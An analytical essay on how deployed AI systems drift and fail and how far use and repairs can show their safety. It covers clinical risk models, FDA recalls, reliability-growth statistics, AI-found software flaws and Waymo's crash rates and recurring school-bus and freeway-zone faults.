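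The US Veterans Health Administration scores more than five million patients for their risk of dying or going into hospital within 90 days, and treats the top tenth as high-risk. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) found no significant change in the score's performance before the pandemic. Between the 2016 and 2020 scores, however, the share of high-risk patients who died or went into hospital fell from 18.3 to 14.3 percent, although the AUC stayed stable.

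Most of that fall appears to be label shift, a change in how often the outcome occurs. The share of all patients who died or went into hospital dropped from 3.8 to 3.0 percent, perhaps because people avoided hospitals. In both periods, about 48 percent of the patients who died or went into hospital were in the high-risk group. If that figure had stayed exactly the same, the lower overall rate alone would have reduced the high-risk group's rate from 18.3 percent to about 14.4. This would also explain why Kolla and colleagues could not reduce the drift by removing the inputs that had changed most. The score still ranked patients about as well as before, but staff who offered extra care to everyone in the top tenth reached more people who would have survived and stayed out of hospital for those 90 days anyway.

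Smaller changes in hospital routine can harm a model's performance just as much. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) studied a model that predicts hospital deaths, using records from seven Toronto hospitals. At one hospital, doctors changed how often they ordered two common blood tests, and the model's AUC for patients with respiratory disease dropped by 0.12. But when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of another test, the researchers detected no shift.

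Few studies examine what happens when a hospital switches to a new record system. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) provides the closest evidence, following four AI systems in routine use at a large healthcare organisation. Missing inputs and late data were more consistently associated with worse performance than changes in the patients were. A new record system could plausibly cause both of these data problems, which are easy to monitor.

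Kopanitsa found that calibration often worsened before the AUC did. A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs, so that about 20 percent of patients with a predicted risk of 20 percent have it. The AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients by risk. If every predicted risk doubled, the AUC would stay the same, but a hospital using those predictions to plan its beds would prepare far too many.

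### What retraining restores

Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) measured errors of this kind in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*. They trained a model on emergency patients at one Western Australian hospital in 2016 and 2017, then used it to predict how many later arrivals would need a bed. Its AUC averaged 0.875 from 2018 to 2023, slightly higher than in training. But its forecasts, which had been almost exactly right on the training data, were off by an average of 7.4 beds a day. Retraining every three or six months cut the error to between 4 and 4.5 beds, though it still grew over the years. Each retraining used all the data since 2016, which probably gave recent changes too little weight.

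*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (2026) reports that retraining worked better in a children's emergency department. Without retraining, the AUC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, and the daily bed error rose from 2.7 to 10.6. With weekly retraining, the AUC fell only to 0.838, and the bed error improved to 1.8. Monthly retraining did about as well overall.

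Updating models after release has had mixed results. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (2025) followed three models for surgical patients over ten years and updated them whenever their calibration slipped. The updates restored both calibration and accuracy in the readmission model. In the death and pneumonia models, they kept calibration steady but did not restore the lost accuracy. In Toronto, Subasri and colleagues got better performance by updating a model when they detected a shift in the data than by updating it on a fixed schedule or leaving it alone. Training for longer on the new data made the model lose useful patterns it had learned from older data.

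The Australian, paediatric and Toronto results come from simulations on past records, in which the models' predictions did not influence anyone's treatment. Retraining is riskier when a model's predictions do influence treatment.

### When a good alert looks wrong

Suppose that 100 patients arrive with the same warning signs, and that 40 of them will develop sepsis if nobody intervenes.

1. The model correctly predicts a risk of 40 percent. The hospital alerts staff at 20 percent, so they get an alert for each patient.
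2. Staff act on 80 percent of the alerts, and treatment prevents sepsis in 75 percent of the patients who would otherwise have developed it. That spares 24 patients, and 16 develop sepsis.
3. The records now show 100 alerts and 16 cases. The alerts look much less accurate than they were, and a monitor may report that the model has drifted.
4. The developer retrains the model on these records. It learns that patients with these signs have a 16 percent risk.
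5. Since 16 percent is below the threshold, the next 100 such patients trigger no alert, and 40 of them develop sepsis.

In general, if r is the risk without an alert, a is the share of alerts that staff act on, and e is the share of cases that treatment prevents, then:

observed risk = r × (1 − a × e)

The more useful the alert is, the more misleading the new data become. The retrained model's 16 percent is the correct risk for patients whose doctors receive an alert, but the decision to send one should depend on the risk without it, which is 40 percent. A later retraining might restore the 40 percent estimate and bring the alerts back, but only after patients had gone without them.

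Bias can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered both antibiotics and a test for infection, such as a blood culture. An alert may prompt those orders, and it would then be counted as correct even if the patient did not have sepsis. The researchers acknowledge that this may have inflated the revised model's measured accuracy. They were somewhat reassured that the rate of sepsis did not change after the switch. That is reasonable, although the rate would also stay level if prevented cases offset extra diagnoses.

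Hospitals can collect data unaffected by a model's alerts by running the model silently before the alerts go live, as Tuttle and colleagues did. Once the alerts are live, hospitals could withhold them for a few randomly chosen patients, but that is hard to justify if the alerts might save lives. Wong, Currey and colleagues could not test both versions silently because the hospitals depended on the alerts for care. Recording who received treatment helps only partly, since doctors tend to treat the sickest patients first.

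The clearest way to judge an alert is to compare how patients do with and without it. Wong, Currey and colleagues did not measure whether the revised model reduced deaths, so the evidence that it predicts better is much stronger than the evidence that it saves lives.

### Approving updates in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many AI systems as medical devices. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation before significantly changing a device, which discourages frequent updates. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve certain future changes together with the original device.

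In such a plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of a model that reads X-rays might plan to retrain it each year on images from new scanners, and would specify which data to use and how accurate a new version must be. If a version passes, the manufacturer can release it without another application. Any change outside the plan goes through the ordinary process. The FDA finalised its non-binding guidance for AI devices at the end of 2024, according to TechTarget's *Public companies linked to 92% of AI medical device recalls*.

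In the sepsis example, the retrained model would pass a calibration test on recent patients, because it predicts that 16 percent will fall ill and 16 percent did. But the alerts had influenced those outcomes, so a careful update plan would require test data unaffected by them, or a check on how patients fare after the update.

There is still very little evidence on whether these plans make devices safer. A fair assessment would compare devices with and without a plan and count both the updates that helped and those the manufacturer had to reverse.

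### Recalls

Recalls give a rough idea of how often authorised devices go wrong. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records and found that 60 of them, or 6.3 percent, had at least one recall. These devices had 182 recalls in total, 109 of them for errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared by the same regulatory route. By the end of the study, 59 percent of the recalls were still unresolved, including 20 that had been open for more than three years.

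Many of the devices were new and had not had time for a late recall, which makes recalls seem to come earlier than they do. Lee and colleagues also estimated the timing in a way that allows for this, and found that about 3.4 percent of devices had their first recall in the first year and another 3.1 percent in the next two years combined. The risk still seems highest at the start, when a device is first used on ordinary patients.

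It is less certain whether testing on patients beforehand prevents recalls. Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Ren, Fraser and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 903 devices, 43 of which were recalled after a median of 458 days. Devices with no information on clinical studies had 1.39 times the recall rate of devices with published ones, but the interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are also compatible with no difference. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm Lee and colleagues' numbers.

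A recall also requires someone to notice the fault and act on it. Publicly traded companies made 53 percent of the devices that Lee and colleagues studied but accounted for 92 percent of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investors may press these companies to launch too early. Large companies may also have more customers to find the faults. The count leaves out software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls, so a company that quietly fixes a faulty model can look safer than one that announces the problem.

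## How many failures use can reveal, and how fast fixing them helps

A manufacturer can repair or recall a faulty device only after the fault shows up, and a rare fault may take millions of uses to appear. The amount of use therefore limits what a developer can know about a system's safety and how quickly repairs can improve it.

### A record without failures

Suppose a chatbot answers 3,000 questions about medicines without a dangerous error. Its true error rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. If each answer has a probability p of being dangerous, the chance of n safe answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn). That chance falls to 5 percent when pn is about 3, because −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0. This gives the rule of three:

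95 percent upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3/n

If the chatbot then answers a million such questions a day, its clean record is compatible with up to 1,000 dangerous errors a day.

The rule assumes that the system stays the same, that somebody would have noticed a failure, and that future uses resemble past ones. The last assumption is especially risky for software. A bridge that holds a ten-tonne lorry will hold a nine-tonne one, but a program that handles one date correctly may crash on the next. Littlewood and Strigini (2000) say in *Software Reliability and Dependability* that you usually can't infer from failure-free operation in one context that a digital system will work acceptably in a similar one.

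Kalra and Paddock applied this arithmetic to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. A driverless fleet would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) miles, or about 275 million, without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it is no deadlier than that. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

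A safe fleet could easily fail this test. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5 percent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and a fleet twice as safe would have about a 22 percent chance. After one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

Showing that driverless cars are safer than people takes much longer. With r₀ for the human rate and r₁ for the cars' true rate, Kalra and Paddock's formula for the miles needed is:

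n = r₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (r₀ − r₁))²

The number 1.645 corresponds to 95 percent confidence, and 0.842 to an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The table gives the results for cars that are 20 percent safer than human drivers.

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles with no such event needed to show a rate no higher than that | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
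| Miles needed to show a rate 20 percent lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Larger improvements take fewer miles to demonstrate. By the same formula, cars with half the human death rate would need about 1.1 billion miles rather than 11 billion. Developers can also compare crashes and injuries long before deaths. A study of Waymo reported by The Drive covered about 50 million driverless miles, less than a fifth of the 275 million needed to compare death rates even if no deaths occurred.

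Outsiders may not know how many miles a company's self-driving vehicles have driven. US companies have to report crashes of these vehicles but not their mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. The human death rate used for comparison also changes over time. In the US, it was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. And each time a developer changes the software, the old version's miles become weaker evidence about the new one.

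Driving can help make an autonomous car safer even when the miles are too few to prove it safe. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* argues that the cars improve faster the more they drive in varied conditions. How much faster they improve depends on whether the failures come from a few common faults or many rare ones.

### Common faults and rare ones

Suppose two systems each fail once in 10,000 uses. The first has a single fault that causes all its failures. The second has 1,000 faults, each of which causes a failure once in 10 million uses. In a million uses, each system fails about 100 times.

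In the first system, the fault will almost certainly cause a failure within those million uses, and repairing it ends the failures. In the second, each fault has about a 90 percent chance (e^(−0.1)) of causing no failures in that time. If the developer repairs every fault that does cause one, about 905 of the 1,000 remain, and the system still fails about 90 times per million uses. Cutting its failure rate by 90 percent would take about 23 million uses, compared with 23,000 for the first system.

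If fault i strikes at a rate of rᵢ per use, the expected failure rate after n uses is:

remaining failure rate = sum over all faults of rᵢ × e^(−rᵢn)

Each term is the fault's rate multiplied by the chance that no one has noticed the fault so far. The formula assumes that someone notices every failure and that the developer immediately repairs its cause without creating a new fault.

Most real systems have both common and rare faults, so early progress can be misleading. Suppose that half of the failures come from one fault that occurs once in 20,000 uses, and the other half come from 500 faults that each occur once in 10 million. The failure rate halves within about 100,000 uses, as the developer finds and fixes the common fault. Halving it again takes about 7 million uses.

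Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, showed that the formula has a useful upper limit. Very common faults will already have shown up after n uses, and very rare ones add little to the failure rate. The faults that add the most are those in between, which cause a failure about once in n uses. No single fault can add more than 1/(en) to the expected failure rate, where e ≈ 2.718, so the rate for a system that began with K faults is at most K/(en). For 1,000 faults and 10 million uses, that is about 37 failures per million uses. Bishop and Bloomfield tested the limit on a set of three programs with 31 known faults, and most of the observed times to failure were longer than the predicted minimum.

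If a fault has to cause d failures before the developer corrects it, the limit becomes d times as high. Unreported failures have a similar effect. If users report only 2 percent of failures, a million uses reveal only as much as 20,000 uses would with perfect reporting. The fault that causes a failure once in 10,000 uses, which seemed certain to be revealed, then has a 14 percent chance (e^(−2)) of remaining unreported.

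A developer rarely knows how many faults a system has, but can estimate how many failures come from faults that nobody has seen. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is:

chance that the next failure is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / failures seen

The first imaginary system produces 100 failures, all of one kind, so no kind appears exactly once and the estimate is zero. The second produces about 100 failures of 95 kinds, 90 of which appear exactly once, so the estimate is 90 percent. Both estimates are about right. Dividing those 90 kinds by the million uses gives the failure rate that would remain if the developer fixed every kind of failure seen so far.

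This works only if the developer counts failures over a period without repairs, because a repaired fault can't cause a second failure. The estimate also depends on what counts as the same kind of failure. It will be too high if the developer counts every wording of one wrong answer as a separate kind.

### The reliability growth curve

Engineers often summarise a system's history of failures and repairs with a reliability growth curve:

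N(t) = λt^β

N(t) is the expected number of failures in the first t uses, λ sets the scale, and β describes how the failure rate changes. If β is 1, failures occur at a constant rate and the repairs have no measurable effect. Failures become rarer if β is below 1 and more frequent if it is above 1.

With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, a system fails 100 times in its first 10,000 uses and 1,000 times in its first million. The failure rate after t uses is λβt^(β−1), so this hundredfold increase in use cuts the rate by 90 percent, from one in 200 uses to one in 2,000. With β = 0.9, the same increase would cut it by only 37 percent.

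Repairs that introduce faults push β up. If every ten repairs create three new faults like the ones they removed, clearing 100 faults takes about 143 repairs (100/0.7). If every ten create ten, the number of faults never shrinks. Bishop and Bloomfield are fairly optimistic about occasional bad repairs, because continued use is likely to expose the new faults too. Continual updates, though, keep adding faults that use has had little time to expose.

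The curve is informative only if t measures use rather than calendar time. In *Software metrics*, Fenton and Neil (1999) thought growth models could predict accurately if they had enough failure data from representative use.

### Evidence from ordinary software

Edward Adams of IBM published the classic evidence on rare faults in 1984, using service records for nine of the company's software products. In each product, about a third of the faults were so rare that a machine would encounter any given one only about once in 5,000 years. IBM could detect them because its customers together ran the software for many thousands of years. Fenton and Neil, summarising the work, note that a small share of the faults caused most of the failures.

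Adams used this pattern to ask when customers should install fixes for problems they hadn't had. A customer who runs one machine for ten years has about a 0.2 percent chance of encountering a given 5,000-year fault. If the fix is more likely than that to cause equally bad trouble, the customer is better off without it. Adams concluded that most of the benefit of preventive fixes came from a relatively small number of common faults, which users found early in a product's life. For most faults found later, he concluded, the typical customer should wait for a problem to occur before installing the fix.

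This advice does not apply to security flaws, because an attacker can trigger a rare fault on purpose. The evidence is mixed on whether fixing such flaws leaves fewer to find. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a given piece of software at a constant rate for long periods. Ozment and Schechter responded in 2006 with *Milk or Wine*, a study of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long prioritized security. They traced 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years to the versions that introduced them. About 62 percent were already in the software when that period began.

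People reported 58 of these older flaws in the first half of the period and 28 in the second, for a total of 86. On the growth curve, that would correspond to a β of about 0.57, since 86/58 ≈ 2^0.57. However, a different growth model fitted best, one in which each repair helps less than the one before. Ozment and Schechter used that model to estimate that people had found about 68 percent of the older flaws by the end of the period. Half of the older flaws reported took at least 2.6 years to be found.

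Fewer of the original flaws therefore seem to remain, but later versions of OpenBSD added 53 of the 140. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, extended the study to 2020 and found that the number of flaws per line of code fell in almost every release, but fluctuated without clear improvement in newly written code. The most recent releases may look better than they are, because people have had less time to find their flaws.

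Ozment and Schechter could not measure how many people were searching for flaws or how skilled they were, so fewer reports could mean either fewer flaws or less effort to find them. Fenton and Neil describe two releases of a large commercial system in which nearly all the faults found before release were in parts of the program that showed almost none in operation. They suggest that those parts were better tested.

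AI has recently made searching for software flaws much cheaper. In April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that an Anthropic model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that lets an attacker crash a machine over the network. The thousand runs that found it cost less than $20,000 in total and also produced several dozen other findings. Ordinary use would practically never have revealed the flaw, because triggering it takes a packet with a number about two billion away from anything a normal connection would send. But an attacker who knew about it could use it repeatedly.

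A better search can greatly increase the number of flaws found, as it did for the browser Firefox. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, an earlier Anthropic model led to fixes for 22 security flaws in Firefox 148, and the newer one led to fixes for 271 in Firefox 150. In April 2026 Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, about as many as in the previous 14 months, CryptoSlate reported. The number rose mostly because Firefox's developers had become better at finding old flaws, but a growth curve fitted to these numbers would suggest that the browser had suddenly become much less reliable. Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, called the defects "finite" and said that defenders could now find them all, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. That is plausible for code that doesn't change, but Firefox's developers keep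 adding to theirs.

### Why learned models are different

Bishop and Bloomfield's limit depends on three assumptions: removing one fault leaves the others unchanged, the pattern of use stays stable, and developers detect and correct every fault as soon as it causes a failure. These assumptions often fail slightly for ordinary software, but all three can fail badly for learned models.

In ordinary software, a programmer can often trace a failure to particular lines of code and change only those. A language model's answers, by contrast, depend on parameters that it also uses for many other tasks, so training away one failure can change how often others occur. Retraining on one wrong answer sometimes corrects many related ones, but it may fix only the answer to the reported wording. Kelly and colleagues found narrow failures, often on just one of four versions of a question, which suggests that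 what looks like one fault can behave like many small ones.

Retraining also makes much of the evidence from earlier use no longer count. For a fault that a repair introduces, Bishop and Bloomfield count only the use since that repair. Applied strictly, this rule restarts the count at zero after any update that could have altered every answer, because all the faults are then new. A developer who retrains a model every month would never have more than a month's experience with any version. This is too pessimistic in practice, because successive versions often share strengths and weaknesses, but nobody has a general formula for how much of the old evidence still applies.

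The pattern of use also changes, because people give a more capable model harder tasks and attackers look for whatever still fails. Bishop and Bloomfield expect failures to rise temporarily whenever software enters a new area of use, because the faults there have had no chance to show up. Failures are also harder to detect than in ordinary software, since a confident wrong answer may not be as obvious as a crash.

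Even checking a single repair takes more work with a chatbot than with a conventional program. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a conventional program that fails on a particular input will fail on it every time, given the same internal state and timing, until someone removes the fault. A chatbot can answer the same question correctly nine times and wrongly the tenth. By the rule of three, 30 correct answers in a row after a patch show only that the failure rate on that question is below about 10 percent. Lowering that bound to one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 correct answers in a row, and the developer would have to repeat the test after each later update.

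## Driverless cars: a falling crash rate and faults that return

Driverless cars are easier to track over time than chatbots, because crashes leave records and mileage measures how much the cars are used. Waymo's cars crash far less often than human drivers do. It is less clear that they have become safer with experience. Waymo updated its cars to remove two dangerous faults, then had to address both again.

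### Compared with human drivers

The most useful outside estimate comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that American car insurers fund. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's crashes from 2021 to 2024 with those of human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver in that time, and people drove about 222 billion.

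It was difficult to count the same kind of crash for human drivers and self-driving cars. People generally have to report a crash only if it injures someone or causes more than about $1,000 of damage, and many don't report it even then. Around half of all crashes are never reported to the police. Until the rules changed in 2025, companies with self-driving cars had to report almost any contact, including a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot.

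According to IIHS, the researchers dealt with this by first removing hundreds of duplicate records from the federal crash reports of all self-driving companies. They then dropped cases in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash had occurred. That left 736 crashes. They read the description of each one and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. An inflated airbag counted, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene did not. Only 22 percent of the crashes met this standard. Waymo's cars were involved in 89 of them, and in 64 of those the car had no driver at the wheel.

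Those 64 crashes amount to about 1.3 per million miles, 68 percent below the human rate. Allowing for chance variation in the crash count, the reduction is between roughly 59 and 75 percent if the human rate and the researchers' judgements are exact. Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 percent higher, but the sample was small because the service had begun there only in 2024.

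The types of crash make the result more believable. Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40 percent less often than human-driven cars were. We would expect this difference if Waymo's cars drive more carefully, because careful driving does more to prevent hitting the vehicle ahead than to prevent being hit from behind.

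The comparison is biased against Waymo in one way, because the human figure includes only crashes that people reported, while the Waymo figure includes every crash that a reasonable person would have reported. The researchers also relied on descriptions written by the companies themselves, which could bias the comparison in Waymo's favor.

### Has the rate fallen with experience?

A low crash rate could mean that Waymo learned a lot from driving on public roads, or that its cars were already good when it removed the drivers. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing how the rate changed over time.

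Waymo publishes its total driverless miles and crash rates since the service began on its safety page. The crash rates change slowly because each new version still includes all the old miles. But subtracting an older version's totals from a newer one's gives the rate for the months in between. The version with data through December 2025 covered 170.7 million miles, and the version with data through June 2026 covered 271.3 million.

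The later total includes 8.6 million miles in Atlanta that are not in the earlier one, so the table covers only Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Austin. The crash counts come from multiplying each city's published rate by its miles, and they agree with the totals on the page.

| Four cities | Through December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 170.7 million | 92.0 million |
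| Crashes with a reported injury | 122 | 54 |
| The same, per million miles | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Human benchmark, per million miles | 3.90 | 3.28 |
| Waymo's rate compared with the benchmark | 82% lower | 82% lower |
| Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag inflated | 48 | 30 |
| The same, per million miles | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | 3 | 0 |

The injury crash rate fell by 18 percent, but with so few crashes, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 40 percent fall to a 13 percent rise. On the reliability growth curve, the 18 percent fall corresponds to a β of about 0.85 (range about 0.65 to 1.1), where a β of 1 would mean no improvement.

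The trend is harder to read because the share of miles driven in each city changed. Los Angeles, where Waymo's injury crash rate is the highest of the four cities, accounted for 22 percent of the miles before 2026 and 32 percent afterwards. That shift alone would raise the combined rate. If each city had kept its old rate, the cars would have had about 69 injury crashes in the first half of 2026. They had 54, which is 22 percent fewer, though the data are still compatible with no improvement.

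But the cars also drove on different roads within each city. Waymo adjusts its human benchmark to the areas where its cars drive, because people crash more often in city centres than in suburbs. The benchmark for the new miles was about 16 percent lower than for the old ones, which suggests the cars had moved to easier streets. Most of that drop came from the San Francisco Bay Area, where the benchmark fell from 7.5 to about 5.3 injury crashes per million miles.

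Nearly all of Waymo's apparent improvement disappears after allowing for this. Its crash rate was 81.7 percent below the human benchmark through 2025 and about 82.1 percent below it in the following six months. The comparison assumes that Waymo calculated the benchmark the same way both times. The margin of error is also wide enough to allow for an improvement of about 29 percent or a worsening of about 35 percent.

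The other measures are inconclusive. Airbag crashes became 16 percent more frequent, with an interval from 26 percent less frequent to 83 percent more. Serious injuries look better, because the number of such crashes stayed at three while the mileage grew by more than half. But at the old rate, only 1.6 would be expected in the additional 92 million miles, with a 20 percent chance of none. Waymo also leaves a crash out of this count until it has the police report, so the count may still rise.

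An older figure makes the airbag trend look even stranger. Elsewhere on the page, Waymo uses 34 airbag crashes in its first 71.1 million miles as a worked example. Combined with the later totals, that figure would put the rate at 0.48 crashes per million miles over those first miles, 0.14 from then until the end of 2025, and 0.33 after that. Learning seems unlikely to explain a 70 percent fall followed by a doubling. A change in how Waymo counts these crashes is more likely, since the company notes that it sometimes revises its methods.

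There may also be less left to learn from crashes than the totals imply. Of Waymo's 183 injury crashes in all five cities, 88 were front-to-rear collisions, and the insurance institute's figures suggest that another driver usually caused those. Better software can prevent some of them, for example by braking less abruptly, but it can't control how closely other drivers follow.

The public data do not show that continued driving keeps lowering Waymo's crash rate, but experience may still have helped. Waymo had been testing cars since 2009, and most of its learning may have come before the first driverless mile. Holding the rate steady while adding cities and replacing software is also an achievement.

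### School buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In September 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping for these buses. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, describes the fault as a regression.

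The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how they predicted what other road users were about to do. After that, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and set off again to clear the way. Both functions were sensible on their own, and testing them separately might well have missed the problem.

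Waymo's own monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour and then passed a bus. Engineers found the cause in October, and on 30 October Waymo decided not to wait for its next regular release. It updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known case. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that media reports prompted the agency to open an investigation on 17 October.

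The violations continued. In a letter of 20 November, Austin ISD (2025), the city's school district, counted 19 since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Five happened after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that an update was in place. In one of those five, a car drove past the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. Some of the five cars may not have had the update yet, because the rollout took until 17 November. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children travel to and from school.

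Waymo declined. It announced a recall in early December but believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The recall covered 3,067 vehicles and was mostly a formality, since Waymo owns all the cars and had already updated them. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

The district's transport director told School Transportation News that the district then lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers for four hours of testing, and recorded two or three more violations afterwards (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations. At least five of those came after 20 November, when every car had the update, which is roughly one per school week excluding holidays. The rate may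 have dropped from 1.5 a week, but five cases are too few to tell.

One of the later violations had a different cause. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on the morning of 12 January. The car then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

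The car had stopped, as the update intended, and the mistake came from the person who answered its confirmation request. A test of the software alone would have counted this as a success until that answer arrived. Waymo's confirmation requests had also caused trouble three weeks earlier, during the San Francisco power cut, because answers came too slowly. How well an update that makes cars ask for help more often works depends on how quickly and accurately people answer.

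Human drivers also often pass stopped school buses illegally. Five other vehicles passed the same bus that morning, and cameras on Austin's school buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. Nobody has published how often Waymo's cars meet a stopped bus, so it is unknown whether they pass illegally more or less often than people do. But a fine gives only the fined driver a reason to drive differently, while Waymo can in principle correct every car at once, which is why failures after a correction matter.

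In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the repair was adequate. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo reported the update complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

Most of the incidents could have come after the update even if each encounter with a bus had become much safer. The fault existed for about eight weeks before the update was complete, while the period afterwards could include most of a school year and a growing fleet. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the agency has kept the total confidential and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March. If Waymo is right, it may have solved the problem, but some months after it first believed it had.

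### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's second recurring fault is driving into roadworks. According to Waymo's chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one car in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into a freeway construction zone on 11 April 2026, and five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had given the cars better information about planned closures.

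That measure did not prevent the next incidents. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes with active construction. The cars had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much weight to avoiding another freeway hazard, or both. Better information about planned closures would not necessarily help with either problem. Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

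Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. Its first filing with NHTSA, on 17 June, described the remedy only in general terms, but the remedy was in place by the time Waymo amended the filing on 2 July. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also made it easier for remote workers to help a car that had entered a zone. Cars began to return to freeways on 25 June, and every driverless car had the update by 29 June.

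Three months later, Waymo began recording entries again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 10 November, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and drove briefly on the shoulder. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

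California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues driverless car permits, barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. The department called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. The ban applies to Waymo's permits for carrying passengers and for driverless testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026), and it stays in place until Waymo corrects the problem (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Within a week Waymo had stopped using freeways everywhere, which affected five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

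Waymo then filed two more recalls. One concerns closed freeway lanes. It had no final remedy at the end of November, so Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways as a temporary remedy. The other concerns cars that did not stay stopped when a police officer directed traffic by hand. Waymo had updated the software to address that fault before it filed the recall.

Press accounts disagree on how many vehicles the November recalls cover. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871, but that is the number in the June filing. Rivers, who cites the new recall documents, gives 4,488. The table lists Waymo's recalls since December 2025. One of them, from May, was for cars that slowed down and then drove into standing water. NHTSA acknowledged that recall when Waymo had only an interim remedy.

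| Waymo's filing | Fault | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Driving on past a stopped school bus | 3,067 | Update completed in November 2025, under federal review a year later |
| May 2026 | Driving into standing water | 3,791 | Interim remedy at the time of filing |
| June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Update completed on 29 June |
| November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No final remedy by 30 November |
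| November 2026 | Not staying stopped for manual traffic control | 4,488 | Update made before the filing |

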